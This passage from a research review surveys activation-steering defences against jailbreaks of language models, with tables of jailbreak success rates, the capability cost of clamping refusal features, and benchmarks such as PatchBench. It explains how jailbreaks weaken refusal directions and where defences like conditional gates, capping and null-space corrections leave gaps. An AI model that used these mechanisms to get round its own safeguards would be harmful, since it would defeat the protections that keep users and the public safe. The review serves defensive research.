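The auditors then removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the activations. This reduced the effect on jailbreak success by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models, which is surprising given how much the cosine predicts. A likely reason is that a vector pointing against the refusal direction also tends to point against other directions that the safeguard uses. The cosine would then reflect opposition to all of these directions, but the auditors removed the component along only one. Later layers may also rebuild that component.

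Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rogue Scalpel* that adding even a random direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt. They also found that sparse autoencoder features that weakened refusal were almost at right angles to the refusal direction, so overlap with that direction can't be the only cause.

Two of the auditors, Li and Kasneci (2026), later found a better direction to remove. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, they searched for a direction whose removal from a steering vector would restore refusals of harmful requests, while keeping the vector's intended effect and not increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average success rate of jailbreaks.

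| Vector added | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction from the steering vector eliminated almost all the damage and mostly preserved the steering effect. In the Qwen models, jailbreaks succeeded less often than without steering, so the edited vector must have strengthened the safeguard somewhat. This is good evidence that a steering vector's harmful side effect can be separated from its intended effect. But the search fits the direction to the vector being repaired, and success on three traits doesn't establish that one direction would work for every vector.

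### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

If refusal and general ability shared most of their directions, a jailbreak that suppressed refusal should also make the model worse at the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss as

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model attempts, so refusals don't lower it. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%.

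Answers to truly harmful questions are hard to grade, and grading them requires a version of the model without the safeguard for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by using an instruction or extra training to make Llama 3.1 models refuse maths or biology questions with known answers. They also reworded maths problems so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training made it refuse them. They then applied eight jailbreaks.

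The loss of accuracy was as high as 92% for one jailbreak and close to zero for others, with no clear relation to how often a jailbreak succeeded. Simply reversing the added refusal instruction returned accuracy to normal. The large losses therefore came from what particular jailbreaks did to the prompt, and losing refusal did not itself reduce accuracy. This test is limited because the added refusals of maths questions may be shallower than a safeguard trained on many kinds of harmful request.

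Larger Llama models did not lose less capability than smaller ones when jailbroken, but a study of newer models found a clear trend. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score.

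| Model | Average relative loss | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.1% | 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking effort | 7.7% | 7.1 |

Losses were larger on questions that need reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average, so high scores on multiple-choice questions may overstate a jailbroken model's usefulness for longer work. However, the strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's score on the science questions by only 2%.

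The questions were harmless ones that the models would normally answer, so the safeguard may not have been active. The study therefore measures how much the wording of a jailbreak disturbs a model. The experiments that induced refusals first, and those that deleted the refusal direction or a safety circuit, are more direct evidence that a model can lose its safeguard and keep its ability.

### Why this separation doesn't help the defender

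If a model remains competent after a jailbreak, the attacker has suppressed the safeguard without removing the ability, so the ability doesn't depend on that safeguard. A defender wants to keep the safeguard and remove the directions the jailbreak exploits. Accuracy measured on a jailbroken model can't show whether this would preserve most of the model's capability, because those directions were still present during the test and the model may have needed them to answer.

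Safety behaviour and general ability may share internal directions because many jailbreaks rely on the model's ability to read unusual text. Many of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the question, and Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lost less accuracy partly because they were better at working out what the question was. In transcripts from three of the models, success at working out the question had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy. Removing this ability might stop these attacks, but it would also make the model worse at reading unusual text for all users.

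Neither study of the jailbreak tax tested this question directly. A direct test would delete the directions that a jailbreak strengthens, then measure both the jailbreak's success and the model's performance on harmless tasks likely to use the same directions, such as writing fiction or deciphering text.

Some overlap between refusal and ability would help a defender. If refusal and maths shared most of their directions, an attacker who suppressed refusal would also make the model bad at maths. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

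### One direction among thousands

The number of directions deleted explains much of why some researchers find that safety behaviour and general ability are separate and others find that they overlap. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, deleting one random direction weakens the reading of a typical feature by about 0.02%, while deleting 1,024 weakens it by a quarter. Arditi and colleagues deleted a single direction, selected partly for its small effect on harmless prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues removed large shares of the available directions, and chose ones that strongly affect behaviour in general.

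Two behaviours can also use the same neurons and still have separate directions. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two neurons' activations, and some maths skill depends on their difference. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so deleting the refusal direction leaves the maths skill intact, whereas switching off either neuron removes one of the two inputs to both behaviours. A model can therefore have a separate refusal direction even if its lists of important neurons overlap, as Li, Su and colleagues found.

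*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) measured the angle between a reasoning direction and a safety direction. The reasoning direction was the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect solutions, and the safety direction was the average difference between activations when refusing and complying. In Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, the cosine was negative throughout the middle and later layers and averaged about 0.13 in magnitude after correcting for directions in which all activations vary strongly. By the squared-cosine rule, deleting one direction would weaken the reading of the other by less than 2%.

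Even so, training these two models on harmless reasoning examples roughly doubled their rate of harmful answers, from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. The angle explains only part of this increase. Activations in the 7B model moved away from safety in all the layers that seemed to matter most, but in the 3B model the direction varied by layer and the average shift was close to zero. Gemma, Ministral and a larger Qwen model did not show the same combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning. Penalising movement along the safety direction during training restored safety in the two affected models and preserved their reasoning scores, so better reasoning didn't require weaker safety.

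Even a small overlap between two directions can matter when activations are pushed along one of them, because the effect on the other grows with the size of the push, while the loss from deleting a direction is fixed. If the cosine between them is 0.13, a push five times a feature's normal strength would change that feature's measured value by 65%.

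## How much ability does constant steering against jailbreaks cost?

The simplest way to use steering as a defence is to apply it to every prompt, which also changes the model's answers to harmless ones. How much ability the model loses depends mainly on how strong the steering is. Steering strong enough to stop most attacks usually damages reasoning, instruction-following or fluency. Weak steering often does little damage but fails against the better attacks.

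### Why weak steering can be cheap

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, argue that the benefit of steering grows in proportion to the size r of the added vector, while the loss of ability grows with r². They measure behaviour as the probability of an acceptable answer minus the probability of an unacceptable one, so it runs from −1 to +1. Under their assumptions,

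behaviour ≥ tanh(c·r + arctanh B₀)

where B₀ is the behaviour without steering and c is a constant. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1, and arctanh is its inverse. The curve is nearly straight in the middle, so there the behaviour improves steadily as r grows. It is almost flat at the ends, which matters for strong jailbreaks. If an attack succeeds half the time, steering with c·r = 0.5 guarantees a success rate of at most 27%. If the attack succeeds 99% of the time, the same steering guarantees only 97%.

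Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability of correctly answering a question unrelated to the steered behaviour. Steering changes the model's score for each possible answer, and they assume these changes are random on unrelated questions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of a set of two-option questions correctly. If steering shifts the gap between the two scores by 0.5, towards the right answer on half the questions and away from it on the other half, the probability rises to 86.8% on the first half and falls to 70.8% on the second. The average is 78.8%, a loss of 1.2 points. Doubling the shift to 1 gives 91.6% and 59.5%, and almost quadruples the average loss to 4.4 points.

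The general argument works the same way. Let X be the change in a wrong answer's score relative to the right one, per unit of steering. Steering multiplies the wrong answer's odds against the right one by

e^(rX) = 1 + rX + r²X²/2 + …

The term rX averages to zero because X is as often negative as positive, but the term with r² remains because X² is never negative.

Two of the assumptions are that the last layer's activation changes in proportion to r, and that this change raises the scores of all acceptable answers over those of unacceptable ones by a minimum margin. The assumption that changes on unrelated questions are random matters more here, because it requires the steered behaviour and the tested ability to be separate. If the steering vector overlaps with a direction the model uses for maths, it will tend to lower the scores of correct maths answers. The term rX then no longer averages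 out, and even weak steering causes a loss in proportion to r.

The theorem about helpfulness also gives only a ceiling:

helpfulness ≤ P₀ ÷ [P₀ + q(1 − P₀)(1 + k²r²/2)]

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, k depends on the size of the random changes, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how loose the ceiling is. With P₀ at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the ceiling at r = 0 is 0.89, higher than the true value. The true value may be far below the ceiling, so the ceiling can't guarantee that the loss is small. The case for weak steering therefore depends on the cancellation and on experiments.

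Suppose, using invented coefficients, that steering of size r increases safety by r and reduces ability by r², measured on the same scale. Then r = 0.1 gives a safety gain of 0.10 and an ability loss of 0.01, and r = 0.5 gives a gain of 0.50 and a loss of 0.25. Beyond 0.5, each further increase in r reduces ability more than it improves safety, and at r = 1 the total loss equals the total gain. If the ability loss were 10r² instead, the best value of r would be only 0.05. The coefficients can't be derived from the theory, so researchers have to measure them for each model and vector.

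### How well the theory fits

Wolf and colleagues tested base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the base models away from obeying harmful requests and agreeing with racist statements. They steered the chat models towards both behaviours, because these models already behaved well. They measured ability with 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects (international law, medical genetics and computer science), and also tested the Llama 2 chat model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

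As the steering strength r increased, behaviour followed an S-shaped curve, while ability peaked near r = 0 and fell roughly as a parabola on both sides. In the Llama 2 models, r = 2.5 was enough to reverse each behaviour and moderately lowered MMLU scores. On unrelated questions, steering changed the scores of likely answers almost randomly, as the theory assumes.

The theory predicts the shapes of the curves better than their sizes. Wolf and colleagues estimated c at 0.1 to 0.3 from the activations, but needed values of 0.5 to 3 to fit the observed behaviour. The tests also used plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, so they don't show how much steering a model needs to resist a jailbreak.

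### Strengthening a refusal feature

O'Brien and colleagues tested jailbreaks on Phi-3 Mini. They recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active when the model refused one harmful request, which gave them 52 candidates. They then clamped each candidate, setting it to the same high value at every token whatever the prompt, and chose the one that most increased refusals of harmful prompts.

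The table shows the effect of two clamp strengths, with a safety instruction in the system prompt for comparison. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a test that includes jailbreak prompts. In the multi-turn attacks, another model leads the conversation step by step towards a harmful request.

| Defence | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
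|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Clamp at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Clamp at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by 5 points but lowered MMLU by another 23 points and GSM8K by another 34. If the loss grew with the square of the clamp, as the theory predicts, the MMLU loss would have risen from 10 points to about 15. It rose to 33, so these strengths are well outside the range where the theory holds.

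The system prompt stopped about as many multi-turn attacks as the stronger clamp and hardly changed the ability scores, though it was much less effective on WildGuard. But the multi-turn figures are unreliable. In another comparison, 71.2% of these attacks succeeded against Phi-3 Mini with a system prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

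Weak clamps were enough against optimised suffixes. Clamping two refusal features at 4 cut the suffixes' success rate from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K rose by 2. This fits the evidence that such suffixes work by weakening the refusal direction, since a clamped feature stays active whatever the suffix does. But O'Brien and colleagues optimised the suffixes against the unclamped model, so an attacker who knew about the clamp might find better ones.

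Weak clamps did little against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's replies. Clamping the main refusal feature at 4 lowered PAIR's success rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%. A clamp of 12 lowered it to 10.0% but also more than halved the GSM8K score.

O'Brien and colleagues also clamped a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B at a range of strengths. Clamp values aren't comparable between the two models.

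| Clamp | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| 1.0 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 60.3% | 7.1% |

Up to a clamp of 2, these results look much like the theory's predictions. Refusals rose almost in proportion to the clamp, and doubling it from 1 to 2 raised the loss on MMLU about fourfold, from 1.1 to 4.6 points. The match may be partly luck, because the loss at 1 is so small. At a clamp of 3, the loss on MMLU was 13 times the loss at 1, rather than the 9 times the theory predicts, and the model could hardly do arithmetic problems. Testing only on MMLU would have missed most of that damage.

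### A control with a philosophy feature

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether these losses occur because the model needs the same features for refusal and for arithmetic. They clamped a different feature in Phi-3 Mini, one that makes it talk about Western philosophy, and the losses were in some cases larger than with the refusal feature. The model brought philosophy into unrelated answers and made false claims, for instance that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

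A special link between safety and ability can't explain this damage, because philosophy isn't a safeguard. Part of the damage evidently comes from the steering method, which forces one feature to a high value at every token, even where it would normally be inactive. The autoencoder itself does little harm. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the model on the autoencoder's reconstructions without steering, its MMLU score fell by 2.3 points and its GSM8K score rose by 3.2.

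The philosophy feature is an imperfect control because it may represent more than philosophy. It came from the same refusal as the other features, and in the initial search, clamping it raised refusals of harmless prompts from about 6% to 30% and lowered refusals of harmful ones from about 58% to 34%.

The loss in ability also varies between refusal features. Clamping a second feature at 12 left the GSM8K score at 76.9%, compared with 35.6% for the main feature, but raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts only to 79.1%. Because the features differ so much, the loss from clamping one is weak evidence about the loss from steering toward refusal in general.

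### Steering with better-chosen features

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* suggests that earlier attempts steered too few features and relied too much on descriptions of what those features represent. Its method compares activations on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. It selects the features that change consistently, often dozens or hundreds, and subtracts their average change.

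The study used public autoencoders for four chat models and tested 12 fixed jailbreaks, seven of which it had not used to select the features. The table shows the safest setting that lost no more than 10 points on any of three ability measures. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. A language model rated the fluency of replies to harmful requests. All scores are out of 100.

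| Model | Safety without steering | Safety with steering | Change in MMLU | Change in IFEval | Change in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | −1.0 | −9.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | −2.6 | −9.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | −0.8 | −6.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | −0.6 | −7.4 | −7.7 |

The models retained knowledge much better than those in O'Brien's experiments, but their safety improved only modestly. All four remained much less safe against PAIR, scoring between 25 and 36 under the same 10-point limit. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score rose from 17.3 to 32.0, and it reached 66.7 when the researchers allowed losses of up to 25 points.

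With no limit on the losses, safety was about 99 in all four models, but fluency was between 0 and 20, so a high safety score can mean only that the replies have become useless. Qwen's fluency fell to 6.1 and its IFEval score fell from 80.2 to 30.0, but its MMLU score was still 73.4, less than a point below normal. Evidently, a model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly when it can no longer write a readable reply.

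The consistent loss was in instruction-following. IFEval scores fell roughly in a straight line as safety rose, without the early stretch Wolf and colleagues describe, where safety improves with little loss of ability. We would expect this if the steering vector overlaps with directions the model uses to follow instructions, because the first-order losses would then not cancel. The overlap is plausible because many jailbreaks work by giving the model instructions that conflict with refusing.

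Ordinary steering with the average difference in activations did about as well as steering with the autoencoder's features in the two Gemma models under the 10-point limit, but it raised safety by only 4 points in Qwen and not at all in Llama. Once someone has chosen the features and the strength, the edit just adds one fixed vector to every activation, so the autoencoder's benefit comes from choosing a better vector. A technically better autoencoder doesn't necessarily provide a better vector, since across 13 autoencoders for the Gemma models, neither sparsity nor accuracy of reconstruction predicted how well steering would work.

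### Adding refusal and deleting what the attack strengthens

Most of these defences add or restore a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, strengthened refusal. The method that steers many features could also weaken features that a jailbreak strengthens, but in Llama 3.1 8B the jailbreaks had made all of the 25 highest-ranked features less active, so steering mainly restored them. The amount of ability a model loses from added refusal is only indirect evidence about whether it needs the features that attacks strengthen, because the loss could be large or small whether or not it needs them.

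To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a plain harmful request has a refusal component of 5 and a fiction component of 0, and the model refuses whenever the refusal component is above 3. Putting the request inside a story changes the components to 1 and 4. The jailbreak vector is the change the story causes: −4 for refusal and +4 for fiction. A defender can delete the fiction direction or subtract the whole jailbreak vector.

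| Prompt | No defence | Fiction deleted | Jailbreak vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a story | refusal 1, fiction 4 | refusal 1, fiction 0 | refusal 5, fiction 0 |
| Harmless request for a story | refusal 0, fiction 4 | refusal 0, fiction 0 | refusal 4, fiction 0 |
| Maths question | refusal 0, fiction 0 | refusal 0, fiction 0 | refusal 4, fiction −4 |

Deleting the fiction feature makes the model worse at stories and doesn't affect maths, but it stops the attack only if that feature was suppressing refusal. Subtracting the vector stops the attack, but also makes the model refuse the harmless story and the maths question. It also gives the maths question an unusual fiction component of −4, which later layers may handle badly. Real vectors are smaller relative to the rest of the activation, and a defender can scale them down, but subtracting a fixed vector always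 shifts the activations of harmless prompts in this way.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested subtraction on four chat models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference between the model's activations with and without the jailbreak, then subtracted this vector at every token. They tested each vector on jailbreaks of its own type and other types, all of which had succeeded without the subtraction. The table shows how many still succeeded with three of these vectors and with a random vector of the same length.

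| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about writing style | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Role-play as an evil confidant | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.7% |
| Request for a Wikipedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Vectors from one type of attack weakened very different attacks, including suffixes of meaningless characters. Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, so they share a sizeable component. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests made the models answer many of those requests, which supports the idea that the vectors contain what makes the attacks work.

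The random vector stopped between 29% and 43% of the attacks, sometimes by cutting the answer short. Some of the apparent protection from any steering may come from this kind of damage, although the jailbreak vectors mostly produced proper refusals. The only side effect Ball and colleagues describe is a small loss of quality, with occasional repetition. They looked at answers to attacks, which provide little evidence about how steering affects answers to harmless prompts.

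Their vectors also mix the two kinds of change. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the activations' similarity to a harmfulness direction, so subtracting a jailbreak vector probably restores some of that similarity and also weakens what the attack added. The experiment can't show which of these effects stopped the attacks.

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that lets the model begin its answer to each harmful prompt, finds the autoencoder features that most support that beginning, and sets them to zero for the rest. Separately, it strengthens a fixed set of refusal features over the first part of the answer. They argue that strengthening refusal alone can be too weak while the features behind the harmful answer stay active. In two small Qwen3.5 base models, the combination greatly reduced harmful answers and largely preserved scores on GPQA and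 MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some earlier methods looked safe in the same tests only because the model's output had collapsed.

This comes closer to deleting what an attack uses, and the ability scores are encouraging. But Ding and colleagues give less weight to features that support fluency or formatting when choosing what to delete, because removing them can make the output collapse. Some features that support a harmful answer are evidently ones the model needs to write anything.

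## Can an intervention be confined to attacks?

Constant steering costs ability because it also changes the activations of harmless prompts. If a defence acts only on some prompts, the average loss on harmless ones is

f × L

where f is the share of harmless prompts on which the defence acts and L is the average loss on those prompts. Constant steering has f = 1. With a perfect detector f would be 0, and the defender could steer as strongly as necessary, because nobody minds if a model answers attacks badly. The loss of ability then depends less on which directions the model needs than on how reliably the defence can tell attacks from ordinary prompts.

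*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods meant to leave harmless prompts unaffected. One of them hardly changed exam scores in some models, but all three made models refuse harmless prompts that share an attack's wording or format.

### A gate in front of the steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a refusal vector only when a prompt meets a condition. Their method, known as CAST, makes the edit

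h' = h + g·a·v

where v is an ordinary refusal vector, a is its strength, and g is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The test uses a second vector c, which represents a kind of prompt, such as a harmful one. The gate opens (g = 1) when

|c·h| ÷ (|c| × |h|) > θ

The left side is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between c and h, so it measures how closely the activation aligns with c, regardless of the activation's length. In practice, Lee and colleagues also squash the projection onto c slightly before comparing.

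To find c for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction. They averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens and took the direction along which the pairs differed most. They then used an automated search to choose the layer, the threshold θ and the side of the threshold that counts as harmful, since in some layers harmful prompts give low readings. A developer can also combine conditions, or reverse one so that the model refuses everything except, say, legal questions. They worked with models of 1.8 billion to 32 billion parameters.

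If the gate opens on 60% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, the other 40% still succeed, however large the strength a is. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic text. In Gemma 2 2B, the gate often stayed shut, so the model kept its abilities but toxicity fell only a little. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST lowered MMLU scores and made the text less fluent.

### Strength that varies with the prompt

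A gate applies the same intervention to a prompt just past the threshold as to one far beyond it. *AdaSteer* (2025) instead sets the strength separately for each prompt, based on the position of its activation along two directions. The rejection direction runs from harmful prompts the model answers to harmful prompts it refuses. The harmfulness direction also starts from harmful prompts the model answers, but runs to harmless ones it answers. Since the model answers both of these groups, the difference between them should mostly reflect harm.

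In the version that Canesse and colleagues implemented, the edit is

h' = h + λᵣ·v + λ꜀·w

where v pushes towards refusal and w counteracts it on harmless prompts. Each λ is a straight-line function of one reading. To fit the first line, they found the smallest push that made the model refuse each harmful prompt it had been answering. To fit the second, they took harmless prompts that the first push had made the model refuse and found the smallest correction that brought the answer back. Fixed limits keep both strengths from becoming extreme.

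The vector w is the harmfulness direction projected onto the rejection direction, so v and w lie along the same line. The harmfulness reading therefore changes how far an activation moves towards refusal, but gives no separate way to spare harmless prompts. *AdaSteer* reports better protection than earlier methods against seven kinds of attack on three models, with little effect on harmless inputs. Because the method depends on the readings, a harmless prompt whose activation lies where attacks usually lie will be steered as if it were an attack.

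### A correction that vanishes on sampled activations

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to build the distinction into the correction itself. They multiply the activation by a matrix Δ and add the result:

h' = h + λΔh

They collect the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b, and require

ΔH_b = 0

Every row of Δ must then be at right angles to every sampled harmless activation, which means it lies in the null space of H_b. A least-squares fit within that space makes Δh as close as possible to the refusal vector r for a sample of harmful prompts. The method should therefore add nothing to the activations of harmless prompts and add r to those of harmful ones, without needing a threshold.

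The condition doesn't guarantee that the intervention will leave harmless activations outside the sample unchanged. Suppose the sampled harmless activations are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a harmful one is (1, 1, 2). The null space is the third axis, and the matrix that multiplies r by half the third coordinate meets both requirements, because it gives the harmful activation exactly r and the sampled harmless ones nothing. Any mixture of the two harmless activations also gets nothing. But a new kind of harmless prompt with activation (1, 0, 0.5) gets a quarter of r, because none of the sampled harmless activations had a component along the third axis.

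A bigger sample helps, but it shrinks the null space. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, 4,096 linearly independent samples leave no direction orthogonal to all of them, and Δ would have to be zero. Canesse and colleagues therefore treated the directions in which the sampled activations were smallest as the null space. Even sampled harmless prompts can then get a small push, which grows with λ. The sample contains only each prompt's last-token activation, so the condition doesn't cover the tokens the model writes afterwards.

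### A limit on how far an activation can drift

The methods so far look for harmful prompts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead look for activations outside their usual range. They had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and subtracted the average activation in character from the average activation as the ordinary assistant. The difference at each layer is an axis v, with the assistant at one end. Jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona tend to move its activations towards the other end.

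Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum value τ for the component along the axis:

h' = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length one and τ = 5. The intervention leaves an activation with a component of 7 along v unchanged, because min(7 − 5, 0) = 0. If the component is 2, the intervention adds 3v, which raises the component to 5. The edit is as large as the shortfall below τ, so an activation that drifts slightly below τ is changed only slightly.

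Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the components in a collection of 912,000 responses, some ordinary and some in character. This value is also close to the average for ordinary assistant responses, so the cap affects some of those too. If ordinary responses lie evenly around their average, about half of them have components below τ, which the cap raises, mostly by a small amount.

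Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, at every token. On 1,100 persona jailbreaks, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Many attacks still got through, because their success rates before capping were 65.3% to 88.5% across the three models. A 60% reduction would lower an 80% success rate to 32%.

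The ability tests were IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench, which measures emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues added up the percentage changes on the four tests and found no overall loss at the chosen setting. Some settings slightly improved individual scores. This is one of the better results for any steering defence, on larger models than most. However, a gain on one test can offset a loss on another in the total, and the researchers used these same tests to help choose the setting.

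None of the four tests measures performance on fiction or role-play, where a loss of capability seems most likely. Harmless requests for a particular authorial voice also moved activations away from the assistant end of the axis. Distance along the axis doesn't measure harm. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

### Choosing what to edit

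A defender can also intervene on every prompt but try to spare harmless ones by choosing more carefully what to change, as in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. The method's modest safety gains depend heavily on comparing activations only on the words of the harmful request and keeping only features that change consistently. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out either step worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and leaving out both made the model safe but nearly useless. The method also discards features that jailbreaks change in more than 95% of the examples, since those probably reflect the jailbreak's template. On 16,072 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, willingness to answer fell more slowly than instruction-following did as safety rose. This kind of steering therefore harms usefulness less by causing refusals than by making the model ignore part of its instructions.

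The study also tested an external filter, OpenAI's Moderation API, on the prompts. The filter did better than steering when steering could lower the score on any ability test by no more than 10 points. The table gives safety scores out of 100, first on the fixed jailbreaks and then on PAIR, the attack that rewrites its prompt after each reply.

| Model | Fixed: no defence | Fixed: steering | Fixed: filter | PAIR: no defence | PAIR: steering | PAIR: filter |
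|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 82.2 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 84.3 | 19.4 | 25.2 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 82.5 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 17.3 | 36.4 | 39.4 |

The filter was safer in all eight comparisons, and it leaves the model unchanged on any prompt it lets through. Steering could make the model safer than the filter did, but only with larger losses of ability. The comparison somewhat overstates the filter's advantage, because the study didn't count the harmless prompts the filter would block.

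Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a true removal in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, a study mainly about a training method. They looked for attention heads that a model needs to comply with jailbreaks, and set the output of those heads to zero. This is the reverse of what Yin and colleagues had found, which was that suppressing certain heads stops a model from refusing.

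They first shortlisted heads by simple measures, such as how much the size of a head's output changed. They then switched off the shortlisted heads on a training set of jailbreaks to find the ones that mattered most, and tested those on held-out jailbreaks. The unedited model complied with 74% of the held-out jailbreaks. Switching off the selected heads reduced compliance substantially, and the shortlist based on output size worked best. Milder edits, such as halving or doubling a head's output, had weak and inconsistent effects. The model's behaviour on ordinary instructions stayed close to the original.

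This is encouraging evidence that a model can lose something a jailbreak uses and still answer harmless prompts. But Gautam and colleagues call the edit coarse, and the harmless prompts were meant to detect over-refusal. They didn't run maths or knowledge tests on the model with heads removed, so they could have missed a loss of ability.

### PatchBench: 400 failures and their neighbours

Broad ability tests and sets of attacks both omit harmless prompts that closely resemble an attack, which are the hardest for an intervention to leave unaffected. PatchBench tests these directly. Canesse and colleagues started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets, removed duplicates and unsuitable items, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. WildGuard, a safety classifier, identified 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. Another model ranked these by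 harmfulness, and the researchers checked the top 200 from each of the eight models by hand, keeping 50 from each, or 400 in all.

Each item is therefore a prompt that a particular model is known to have answered harmfully, so there is something to repair. Around each one, the researchers had a language model write 29 variations, which makes 30 prompts with the original:

- 19 harmful variants, made up of ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling.
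- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure as the original, including any multiple-choice options.
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse its most alarming words.

The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score is the percentage of harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the model refuses. The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse. The second score has a similar purpose to Goyal and Daumé's test of control specificity, but its harmless prompts closely resemble a prompt on which the model is known to fail.

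Canesse and colleagues tested CAST, AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and always-on steering. This table gives the percentage of harmful prompts, originals and variants together, that each model refused.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1% | 32.2% | 31.2% | 18.2% |
| Always-on | 95.6% | 89.9% | 88.4% | 87.1% |
| CAST | 82.5% | 67.5% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
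| AdaSteer | 87.9% | 77.2% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
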